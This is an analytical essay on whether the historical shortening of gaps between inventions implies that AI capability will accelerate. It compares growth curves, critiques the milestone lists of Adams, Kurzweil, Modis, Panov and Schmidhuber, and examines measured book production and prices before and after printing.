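# Does the speeding-up of past technology imply that AI progress will accelerate?

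## The argument from past inventions, and the kinds of growth it involves

Technological acceleration is the idea that technology changes faster and faster, with ever shorter gaps between major inventions. Writers have put it forward since at least the early twentieth century. Many now infer from the shrinking gaps between past inventions that the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems will also improve at an ever faster rate.

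Max Roser, an economist who works on long-run data, gives a compact version of this argument in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). His timeline starts with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. Another 2.4 million years passed before people controlled fire. Agriculture, writing and the wheel all fall within the last 12,000 years, several thousand years apart. After 1800 the inventions are so frequent that Roser stretches the time axis to fit them in. He suggests following single fields along the chart, such as communication, which runs from writing through paper and the printing press to the telegraph, the telephone, the radio and the Internet. Flight runs from the Wright brothers' first attempt in 1903, which lasted less than a minute, to the Moon landing 66 years later.

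Roser argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so technological change could speed up further if artificial intelligence drives it alongside human intelligence. Changes that now take decades might then take a year or less. His claim is conditional, but people who repeat the argument often leave out the condition.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument consists of three claims: that the intervals between major inventions shortened, that they shortened because each advance made the next one easier, and that the same process will make AI capability accelerate. Either of the first two claims can be true even if the one after it is false.

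Even if the intervals between inventions did shorten, self-feeding technology is only one possible explanation. The economic historian Robert Allen credits modern progress to coal, and Deirdre McCloskey credits it to moral values. Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, mentions both views in *Flywheels of progress*. He believes in feedback himself, but writes that after five years on the question he still cannot name the root causes. If coal was the main cause, inventions sped up because people found a convenient fuel, which gives no reason to expect another speed-up.

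The committee behind the 2025 economics Nobel Prize also points out that innovations predate sustained economic growth by millennia, so invention alone did not start a lasting feedback loop. Joel Mokyr, one of that year's laureates, holds that innovation accelerates when scientific breakthroughs and practical knowledge reinforce each other. On his account, the feedback loop depends on this interaction, which was missing for most of history.

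Even if feedback explains why technology as a whole has sped up, a single technology can still stall. Stone tools are a good example because archaeologists can measure their progress by the length of cutting edge a toolmaker gets from a gram of stone. Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel*, by Crawford, reports a rise from 10 millimetres per gram with some of the oldest techniques to 25 with some of the most advanced, a factor of two and a half in a craft more than three million years old. Cutting tools kept improving after that, but with metal instead of stone.

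Roser's forecast is about technology in general. To conclude from it that AI capability will accelerate, one must also assume that AI speeds up AI research and that this help outweighs whatever makes further improvement harder. AI capability could also accelerate through a separate mechanism, even if past inventions showed no pattern.

### Four ways for a quantity to grow

Inventions have no common unit, so measuring how fast "progress" grows requires first choosing a quantity, such as pages printed per day or output per worker. The quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a given time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

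The table follows four imaginary quantities that all start at 100 and all stand at 200, or very nearly, in year 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 198 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 | 278 |
| 19 | 290 | 373 | 2,000 | 363 |
| 60 | 700 | 6,400 | no value after year 20 | 3,926 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 102,400 | no value after year 20 | 9,118 |

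**Linear growth** adds the same amount every year, here 10. The growth rate therefore falls from 10% at the start to 5% by year 10 and 1% by year 90. Successive doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years.

**Exponential growth**, also called compounding, is growth at a constant rate. The quantity in the table doubles every ten years, which comes to about 7.2% a year. It gains 7 units in the first year, 14 in the eleventh and more than 7,000 in the hundred-and-first, because the same percentage applies to an ever larger base. The growth rate never rises, so this is not acceleration. Someone living through it would probably still feel that growth was accelerating, since in any ten-year stretch the quantity gains as much as it had accumulated in all the time before. Crawford cites Benjamin Franklin, who remarked on the rapid progress of science in 1780, as a witness to acceleration, but constant exponential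 growth would have prompted the same remark.

Shrinking intervals between inventions are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose that in the exponential column a milestone, meaning an event that counts as a major transition, comes at every additional 100 units. The quantity reaches 200 after 10 years, 300 after 15.8, 400 after 20 and 500 after 23.2, so the waits are 10, 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 years. They shrink even though the growth rate is constant. If a milestone comes at every doubling instead, the wait is always ten years. Shrinking waits are evidence of acceleration only if each milestone multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the step from writing to printing with the step from the first aeroplane to the Moon landing. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" relies on lists of this kind, so it has the same problem.

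A better test is to plot a measured quantity on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and the line bends upward if the growth rate rises. The economist Paul Romer, whom Crawford quotes, shows that income growth must have accelerated at some point in the past. He starts with an income of $40,000 per person in 2000 and projects backwards at a steady 2% a year. The resulting income for the year 1000 is a hundredth of a cent, too little to keep anyone alive. The calculation doesn't show when the growth rate rose or whether it is still rising.

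**Hyperbolic growth** is the accelerating kind that leads people to talk of a singularity. In the table, the doubling times are 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The formula is 2,000 ÷ (20 − t), where t is the year, and it reaches infinity at t = 20, the singularity date. If each doubling took just 10% less time than the last (10 years, 9, 8.1 and so on), the sum would still be finite, at 100 years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbola that fits past data perfectly must fail at some point before its singularity date. Crawford suggests that some source of friction will presumably leave progress "merely unfathomably fast".

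**Logistic growth**, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate falls from the start, in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached, but the early fall is too small to see. In year 20, the quantity stands at 388 with a ceiling of 10,000, 394 with a ceiling of 20,000, and 400 with no ceiling. A 3% measurement error is enough to hide whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is. With the ceiling of 10,000, the yearly gains keep getting larger for 66 years, until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, even though the growth rate is falling the whole time.

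Real histories can also mix these shapes. In *Flywheels of progress*, Crawford describes long stretches of constant exponential growth, occasionally broken by a shift to a faster rate, as with the Industrial Revolution. Replying to readers of his later essay, on Roots of Progress, he says he does not know whether progress is a smooth accelerating curve or a chain of separate exponentials that only looks smooth from a distance. The difference matters a lot for forecasting. Further acceleration would continue the trend if progress follows a smooth accelerating curve, but if it is a chain of exponentials, the trend is a constant growth rate, and anyone who expects acceleration needs a reason to think another shift is coming.

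### When feedback produces acceleration

Feedback means that an advance increases the means of making further advances. Feedback alone doesn't imply acceleration, because ordinary exponential growth also involves it. Interest in a savings account earns interest, and the young of an animal population have young of their own. Crawford explains why these cases give a constant rate of growth. Each dollar earns the same return however large the account is, and each female has the same number of offspring however many other females there are. For growth to accelerate, it has to improve the mechanism of growth, as it would if the bank paid a higher rate of interest as the balance rose.

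One formula describes linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity Q grows at the proportional rate c × Q^φ, where c is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how the size already reached affects the rate. If φ is zero, size has no effect on the rate and growth is exponential. If φ is above zero, each advance raises the growth rate and growth is hyperbolic, as in the table's example, where φ = 1. If φ is below zero, each advance makes the next proportional gain slower to achieve, and growth is linear when φ = −1. The claim that "technology builds on itself" is therefore compatible with every column of the table. The dispute is over the sign of φ, which depends on whether better tools help inventors more than harder problems hold them back.

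Some technologies improve their own production. Machine tools cut the parts for more precise machine tools, and computers help engineers design the next computers. Other technologies improve invention in general. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), gives the modern example of a laser technique that identifies the chemical elements in a sample. Researchers use it to study deep-sea sediments, Martian rocks and trace elements in food. The laser speeds up work in all those fields without necessarily leading to a better laser.

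Crawford compares progress to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that barely moves under the first pushes, then gathers speed as energy accumulates in it. His account is mostly about inventions helping other inventions through overlapping feedback loops. A larger economy leaves more surplus for research, which raises productivity and enlarges the economy. Better science yields better instruments, which advance science. Better transport widens markets, and wider markets justify spending on transport.

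His main example is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea as early as 1636. Inventors made serious attempts in the 1700s, but some machines bruised the grain and others broke. According to one source, around 1800 a single workman named Stevenson had built almost all the threshing machines in England. Wide adoption came only in the mid-1800s, once machine shops originally set up to build steam engines could make the parts and railways could deliver the product. A medieval inventor would have lacked these machine shops and railways, as well as patents, investors and newspapers to advertise in.

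The case supports the view that inventions depend on one another. It fits less well with fast acceleration in any one field, because the idea of the machine was available for well over a century while whatever was still missing held up progress. Crawford thinks such a gap could now last years at most. He may well be right, but one well-chosen invention is not enough to determine the size of φ, or even its sign.

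Some forces work against acceleration. Mokyr accepts that individuals may find it harder to master existing knowledge, but he attributes this to the continued growth of knowledge and remains optimistic about progress.

A system that helps chemists and doctors speeds up invention in general but benefits AI capability only indirectly, for example through cheaper energy or more money for research, whereas a system that helps build its successor improves AI directly. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, is concerned mainly with the broader effect. He counts three modes of production so far (stone age, agricultural and industrial), each with faster growth in world output than the one before, and names AI as the best candidate for a fourth. Three modes give only two transitions to generalise from. AI could also accelerate output while its own capability grew at a constant rate.

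Crawford also describes where the acceleration would end. If machines replaced labour entirely, output would equal A × K, where K is the stock of capital and A is output per unit of capital. Ignoring wear and tear, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output grows at 5% a year when A is 0.25 and at 10% when A is 0.5. Better technology raises A and therefore the growth rate. Once A reaches the highest value that physics allows, growth stops accelerating but remains exponential for as long as capital can accumulate.

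### Early statements that tied acceleration to machines

The word "singularity" entered this debate through a conversation about technology in general, not thinking machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, his obituary of the mathematician, recalled their conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann had also written about an accelerating industrial revolution in *Can We Survive Technology*, published in Fortune in 1955. He thought this revolution had reached a safety limit because the world was running out of the geographical and political room that had made earlier expansion tolerable.

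*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a mechanism by which AI progress could accelerate. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Here a technology directly improves its own production. The argument doesn't depend on the record of past inventions, and would be equally strong if the intervals between them had been getting longer. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

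Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined the two lines of thought. He opened with the acceleration of technological progress in his own century, but he attributed the singularity to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he noted that von Neumann still seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on computer hardware, which had improved along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". He thus extrapolated a steady trend up to the arrival of superhuman intelligence and expected progress to speed up only afterwards, when that intelligence would be doing the inventing. He also described how he might be wrong. If engineers failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the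 runaway would never start.

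## Lists of milestones from the first stars to the Internet

The best-known version of the argument uses few enough inventions to check by hand. Writing dates from about 3200 BCE, European printing from about 1450 and powered flight from 1903. The two intervals are about 4,650 and 453 years, so the second is roughly a tenth of the first. If each later interval is also about a tenth of the one before, the next milestone comes 44 years later, in 1947, another in 1951, and another five months after that. The intervals after 1903 add up to 49 years, so the series ends in about 1952.

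Adding the Moon landing moves the end of the series slightly later. The interval from 1903 to 1969 is 66 years, about a seventh of the previous interval of 453 years. If the intervals keep shrinking at this ratio, the next one is under ten years and the series ends in about 1980, but people kept inventing things after both that date and the earlier end date.

Any three dates fit a rule of this kind perfectly, provided the second interval is shorter than the first. The rule has two unknowns, the ratio and the end date, and two intervals are just enough to fix them. If the intervals are d₁ and d₂, the series ends d₂² ÷ (d₁ − d₂) years after the third milestone. A fourth date is the first that can test the rule, and here the rule fails, because it puts the fourth milestone in 1947, 22 years before the Moon landing. Switching to the newer ratio makes the rule fit all four dates but leaves no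 further date to test it on.

The choice of inventions matters even more than the ratio. The table applies the same calculation to other selections that seem just as reasonable.

| Milestones | Series ends in about |
|---|---|
| Writing, European printing (1450), steam engine (1775) | 1799 |
| Writing, European printing (1450), flight (1903) | 1952 |
| The same, with the Moon landing (1969) and the latest ratio | 1980 |
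| Writing, European printing (1450), World Wide Web (1990) | 2061 |
| Writing, Chinese printing (about 760), flight (1903) | 2367 |

The sequence also switches halfway from inventions for recording words to inventions for moving people. The extrapolation can end anywhere between 1799 and 2367, so its result depends more on who picked the inventions than on how technology developed.

### Henry Adams's phases

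In *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, the American historian Henry Adams (1909) tried to formulate a law of acceleration. He borrowed the idea of phases from chemistry, where ice turns to water and then to steam, and proposed that human thought passes through similar phases. In his scheme, a Religious Phase lasted until about 1600 and a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He expected an Electric Phase to follow, and then an "Ethereal" one in which thought would deal in pure mathematics.

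Adams assumed a "law of squares", under which the average speed of each phase is the square of the speed of the phase before. He took the duration of each phase to be the square root of the duration of the phase before. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase had lasted 300², or 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he gave as about seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last the square root of that, about four years, and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

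He also considered a Mechanical Phase that ran for another hundred years, to 2000. The next two phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 = 4.5 years, which gives his second end date of about 2025. He called the difference negligible. He allowed that either an indefinitely long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces might follow.

The calculation is flawed wherever the boundaries are drawn, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit. The Mechanical Phase lasted 3,600 months, so the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months and ended in 1905. In centuries, the Mechanical Phase lasted 3, so the Electric Phase would run until about 2073. Adams's phases also do not converge. Repeated square roots approach 1, so if he had continued the series in years, the phases would have approached a year each and gone on forever. He stopped at the fourth phase because he thought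 nothing could come after it.

Adams's measured evidence was much more modest. He estimated that the power at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, an average of once per decade. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a critique of long-range AI forecasting, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace his thinking to a "law of acceleration" he drew in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. Steady doubling is only exponential growth. The further acceleration came from the law of squares, which Adams admitted was an experiment. He left it to physicists to supply the real values.

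### Kurzweil's law and the two long lists

Ray Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in a 2001 essay and at greatest length in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he thinks a new technology then takes over, builds on the old one and improves faster, so that progress across the whole succession keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini point out that he generalised this from the steady improvement of computer chips, then extended it back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

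In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. The number follows from his assumption that the pace doubles every ten years. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the starting pace add up to 20,460 years' worth. Ordinary exponential growth with that doubling time would produce the same total, even though it sounds like extreme acceleration.

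Kurzweil's charts of milestones plot the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened, from the first stars to the present. He calls the pattern exponential. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who builds mathematical models of history, shows that it is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential growth. Korotayev could check only one version of the chart, because Kurzweil did not give the data behind the other.

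The data he could check came from Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva who published his list in 2002 and 2003. The version Kurzweil used has 27 milestones. The first is the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago. Stone tools come twelfth, agriculture nineteenth and writing twentieth. The last, dated to 1995, is the Internet together with the sequencing of the human genome.

Most entries combine several events. The twenty-sixth includes the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, all dated to 50 years before 2000. The aeroplane shares its entry with modern physics, radio, electricity and the car. The Moon landing isn't on the list. Grouping events gives the author a lot of freedom over dates, since he could defend almost any year between 1939 and 1957 for the twenty-sixth entry.

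Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled a similar list at about the same time without knowing of Modis's. His list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

Korotayev turned both lists into rates. If the next milestone came 50 years later, the rate at that point was one-fiftieth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the curve that fitted best. For Modis's list he found

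rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. Around 1829 this gives about one milestone per century, around 29 CE about one per thousand years, and two billion years ago about one per billion years. The singularity date is 2029. Panov's list gave almost the same curve, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and a singularity date of 2027. In both cases R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was about 0.999.

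Korotayev was skeptical at first. He writes that he had many complaints about how the milestones were selected, described and dated, and that he began to take them seriously only when two independent lists produced nearly the same formula. He now thinks the formula reflects a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth.

### How selection alone can produce the curve

In the same period, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, made a third list and then gave a reason to distrust it. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) takes 2040 as the end point and counts backwards in human lifetimes of 80 years. Each milestone is half as far from 2040 as the one before it, with an allowed error of about 10%.

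| Years before 2040 | Date | What Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 20,480 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 10,240 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 5,120 | 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 2,560 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 1,280 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
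| 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, European printing |
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 80 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The match is weaker than it appears. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late thirteenth century, well outside the 10% margin around 1400. Printing appears twice, once for China and once for Europe. There are several events to choose from at every point, so it would be easy to find one that fits.

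Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040 and very much wanted to see the singularity, so he might be picking out the patterns that suited him. He also suspected that people in general, and the history books they write, may give the same amount of space to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago then gets about as many pages as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second is twice as long. This leaves room for only a few events from the remote past, so the recent past seems crowded.

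This habit is enough to produce Korotayev's curve. Suppose each milestone on a list is half as old as the one before. A milestone of age a is then followed by one of age a/2, so the wait between them is a/2 years. The rate is one divided by the wait, or 2/a, so the rate multiplied by the age is 2 for every entry on the list.

This derivation doesn't use the true frequency of events. Suppose exactly one notable thing has happened in a country every year for 4,096 years, and a chronicler chooses the events of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 years ago, and so on down to last year. She has thirteen milestones, and the waits between them shrink from 2,048 years to one. They lie exactly on the hyperbola rate = 2 ÷ age, with a singularity in the year she writes. A successor using the same method 500 years later will find the same hyperbola, with the singularity 500 years later.

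Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 listing European printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage to America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first. If the halving continued, the remaining intervals would add up to 24 years, so the historian would have predicted that history would converge in about 1540. The same calculation gives 1952 for writing, printing and flight.

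The ages don't have to halve for the product of rate and age to stay constant. If each milestone is a third as old as the last, the product is 1.5, and if each is two-thirds as old, it is 3. The constant in Korotayev's formula therefore depends on how closely an author spaces the milestones. Modis's constant of 2.054 means that each milestone is about 51% as old as the one before, and Panov's 1.886 means about 47%.

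The very high R² is also less impressive than it seems. Across the 26 waits between Modis's dates, the product of rate and age, counted to 2029, ranges from 1.3 to 3.0. For example, the formula implies a wait of about 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the listed dates give 1.65 million. An error of this size hardly lowers R², because the ages on the list run from decades to billions of years and a factor of one and a half is tiny on that scale. The two axes are also not independent, because the wait after a milestone cannot be longer than the milestone's age, so only old milestones can have long waits.

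The singularity date depends on only a few entries. Moving it by a century changes the time remaining from the invention of agriculture by less than 1%, and from anything earlier by even less, so four billion years of natural history barely affect the forecast. The date depends mostly on the seven waits since the invention of writing, especially the last ones. In Panov's list the final wait is the 41 years from the "information revolution" of 1950 to the fall of communism in 1991. Multiplying 41 by 1.886 gives 77 years, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027, the same date that the full fit gives. If the entry after 1950 had been the Moon landing of 1969 instead, the same calculation would have given 1986.

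### Whether agreement between the lists is evidence

Korotayev's best reply is that Modis and Panov worked independently. The original versions of their lists shared no sources. Modis used Western works, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were Russian translations. If the curve only reflected one person's choice of milestones, someone using different sources should have produced a different curve.

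The two lists agree on the curve but hardly agree on the events. Korotayev found only one milestone, the origin of life, that has roughly the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov lists seven, with little overlap. Both include the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many animal groups, but Modis dates it to 430 million years ago and Panov to between 590 and 510 million years ago.

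If these were objective turning points, two careful authors should find mostly the same ones. When different events produce the same curve, the common factor is more likely to be how people space events when they summarise the past. Using Russian sources doesn't avoid this problem, since Russian geologists and historians also divide recent times more finely than remote ones. Both authors also wrote just after 2000 and took their last milestone from the 1990s, so their singularity dates were bound to be close. Korotayev himself attributes much of the near-match to coincidence. He notes that Adams's date of 2025 is also close, but Adams reached it by adding a round hundred years to one of his phases.

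There has been one attempt to measure the milestones in a common unit. Korotayev reports that Alexey Fomin calculated that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human-era milestones and the next, and that the waits between milestones shrank by about the same factor. Shrinking waits count as evidence of acceleration only if the steps between milestones are equal in some such way. But this result follows from the spacing of the milestones. When population grows hyperbolically, it is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity date. Any list whose entries reduce that time by a constant factor will therefore show population rising by the same factor from entry to entry, even if the entries have nothing to do with technology.

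The pace of change may still have accelerated, since it is hard to believe that as much happened in an average century of the Stone Age as in the twentieth. But people would produce lists like these whether or not it had, so the lists should change one's view of acceleration very little.

### Slowdown or singularity after 2000

Most of the people who compiled the lists and fitted curves to them did not conclude that a singularity was coming. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029. He interprets the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change declines over the long term, and thinks the decline began some decades ago. His main precedent is world population, which followed a similar formula, published by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, until the early 1970s. Panov calculated a singularity date of 2004 by a different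 method and soon turned to studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

Neither the slowdown nor the singularity can be inferred from the milestones. Panov's list ends in 1991 and Modis's in 1995, so neither covers what happened next. Korotayev bases his case for a slowdown on the analogy with population and on other authors' evidence of weakening growth. The formula must stop holding before its singularity date, but that could happen in 2028 as easily as in 1975.

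Modis also expected a slowdown. He thought complexity grew along a logistic curve that was steepest around 2000. According to Fisher and Severini, he and others argue that everything subject to competition eventually meets limits, so S-curves describe it better than exponentials. Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That describes the dispute fairly, and the data Modis had in 2002 came too early in any such curve to settle it.

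The two readings do imply different dates for later milestones. Continuing Korotayev's formula from Modis's last entry, in 1995, puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the summer of 2026. For Panov's list, the dates are about 2010, 2019, 2023, 2025 and 2026. On the logistic reading, the gaps between milestones should get longer again. The last two gaps in Modis's list are 50 and 45 years, so the next milestone of similar importance would not be due until about 2040.

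The hyperbola implies four or five events since 2010 on the scale of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, which is a lot. The arrival of capable AI language models is a reasonable candidate for one of them, and someone determined to complete the list could probably find the others. The hyperbola seems to be failing already, but nobody can show this conclusively because no author stated in advance what would count as a milestone. The logistic reading fits the period more easily because it did not require any new milestones.

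Schmidhuber's forecasts have the same weakness. His separate series for computing listed the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable design two centuries later, the foundations of computer science in the 1930s and the World Wide Web in 1990. It led him to expect the next radical change by 2015. For history as a whole, Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* placed the next two points in about 2020, when many computers would have more raw computing power than a human brain, and about 2030, when self-improving machines might begin a runaway evolution. The 2015 forecast gave a date but did not specify the change, and most decades include a development that could qualify. For 2015, one could now choose the breakthrough of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

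Forecasts made with S-curves have failed as well. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the adoption of the Internet and expected use to stabilise at around 72% of people. In the United States it has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had described the forecast as notional. Still, Internet use must level off somewhere, because it cannot exceed 100% of people. If the method can get that level wrong, there is little reason to trust the ceiling it finds for the complexity of the universe.

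Fisher and Severini use such cases to argue that Kurzweil and Modis make the same mistake. Both assume that one type of curve governs all of history, and they disagree about which type. Fisher and Severini write that such a model "assumes what it tries to explain", since someone has to decide beforehand which events were important. They see the dispute about AI's future as largely a philosophical disagreement about history, which technical expertise cannot resolve. In their view, to conclude that transformative AI is on the way, a person must believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over very long periods, and that technology will continue to grow exponentially. They consider this burden of proof heavy but not impossible to meet.

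The criticism seems right for lists of milestones. It is less convincing when Fisher and Severini extend it to the whole question of where technology is heading, which they doubt science can answer, because researchers can calculate whether the growth rate rose for something measurable, such as the price of a book or the speed of an aircraft.

They also describe how the belief in acceleration might be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies become convinced that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a strong incentive to build it first. The money and effort they put into that race could speed up AI research even if every list of milestones were worthless as evidence.

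## Writing and printing: the supply and cost of text

*Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. The estimates cover nine centuries before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz with movable type (separate, reusable metal letters) around 1450, and three and a half centuries after. The dates of writing and European printing alone don't show how much text people produced in the 4,650 years between them, or whether production grew faster after printing began.

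### Thirteen centuries of book production

For the period before printing, Buringh and Van Zanden started from a sample of surviving manuscripts and corrected for the regions and periods it covers badly. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), just over a million manuscripts survive, and Buringh assumes that about 25% of all manuscripts disappeared each century. At that rate, each surviving manuscript from 600 represents about 56 originals, and each one from 1450 represents about five.

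For printed books, the two historians counted editions in library catalogues and multiplied the count by an assumed average print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They think their totals are too low, because they counted only works of more than 49 pages as books and made no allowance for editions that have vanished completely. The table shows their estimates as rounded yearly averages.

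| Period | Books produced | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6th century | 14,000 | 140 |
| 7th century | 11,000 | 110 |
| 8th century | 44,000 | 440 |
| 9th century | 202,000 | 2,000 |
| 10th century | 137,000 | 1,400 |
| 11th century | 212,000 | 2,100 |
| 12th century | 769,000 | 7,700 |
| 13th century | 1.8 million | 18,000 |
| 14th century | 2.7 million | 27,000 |
| 15th century, manuscripts only | 5.0 million | 50,000 |
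| 1454–1500, printed | 12.6 million | 270,000 |
| 1501–1550, printed | 79 million | 1.6 million |
| 1551–1600, printed | 138 million | 2.8 million |
| 1601–1650, printed | 201 million | 4.0 million |
| 1651–1700, printed | 331 million | 6.6 million |
| 1701–1750, printed | 355 million | 7.1 million |
| 1751–1800, printed | 629 million | 12.6 million |

Manuscript output was already growing quickly before Gutenberg. It rose 24-fold between the eleventh century and the fifteenth, or about 0.8% a year, doubling every 88 years. Growth was uneven, though. Scribes produced more than four times as many manuscripts in the ninth century as in the eighth, then a third fewer in the tenth.

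Printing then raised yearly output from about 50,000 manuscripts in the fifteenth century to 1.6 million printed books in the first half of the sixteenth, a 32-fold rise over roughly 75 years. At the earlier growth rate, output would have grown by a factor of 1.8. The press therefore put output about 17 times above its old trend, equivalent to about 360 years of growth at the medieval rate.

After the jump, growth returned to roughly its old rate. Output rose eightfold from the first half of the sixteenth century to the second half of the eighteenth, again growing about 0.8% a year and doubling every 84 years. Even this rate may overstate progress after Gutenberg, because about a quarter of the growth comes from the assumption that print runs doubled. The population of Western Europe also roughly doubled, so output per person grew more slowly.

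Including the jump in book production in the later growth rate makes it look as if growth sped up permanently. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020), part of a project that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, fits one exponential up to 1500 and another from then on. The doubling time falls from 104 years to 43, but the second figure is an average over three centuries that include the jump. If the second period instead starts in the first half of the sixteenth century, when the press had already spread across Europe, the doubling time is 84 years.

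AI Impacts also measures the size of each break in years of earlier progress. It finds breaks of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but also breaks of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before the printing press. The data, with only one point per century, is too sparse to show how abrupt any of these changes was. But the earlier breaks show that output could rise well above its trend without printing.

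The data are weak, particularly for the early centuries, and AI Impacts warns that the many corrections make the manuscript estimates fragile. If 30% of manuscripts disappeared each century instead of 25%, the medieval growth rate would be lower by about 0.07 percentage points a year in every century. A constant loss rate therefore can't create or hide acceleration, although one that changed over time could. The jump is not in much doubt, since it would still be more than tenfold if the true number of fifteenth-century manuscripts were three times the estimate.

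Most of the growth in book production before 1450 seems to have come from more people and institutions wanting books, rather than from technology improving itself. Buringh and Van Zanden found that monasteries, universities and the growth of towns together account for almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production per person. Monasteries mattered most in the early centuries, and universities and lay readers later. Copying also became more efficient as paper replaced parchment and university booksellers, under the pecia system, rented out a text in sections so that several scribes could copy it at once.

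### The price of a book

The best price series have the same shape as the output series. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, summarises two of them, both corrected for inflation. The economic historian Gregory Clark finds that books in England became 75% cheaper between 1450 and 1530, then settled at about a third of their price before Gutenberg until the late 1700s. Van Zanden's Dutch prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, a rate of halving about every 32 years, then roughly halved again over the next three centuries.

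Dittmar notes that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. The next large gain came in 1814, when *The Times* of London began printing on a steam-powered press that could produce about 1,100 sheets an hour, several times the speed of a hand press. Even if cheap text makes further invention easier, printing technology itself was slow to improve, and the steam press depended on an engine first developed to pump water out of mines.

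Book prices before printing are not well known. Clark found only 32 English price quotations from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied widely in size and quality. His prices also appear to fall around 1350, which another economist, Timothy Irwin, attributes to the arrival of papermaking. AI Impacts points out that the fall in prices after the printing press may therefore have continued an older trend, but the data are too poor to tell.

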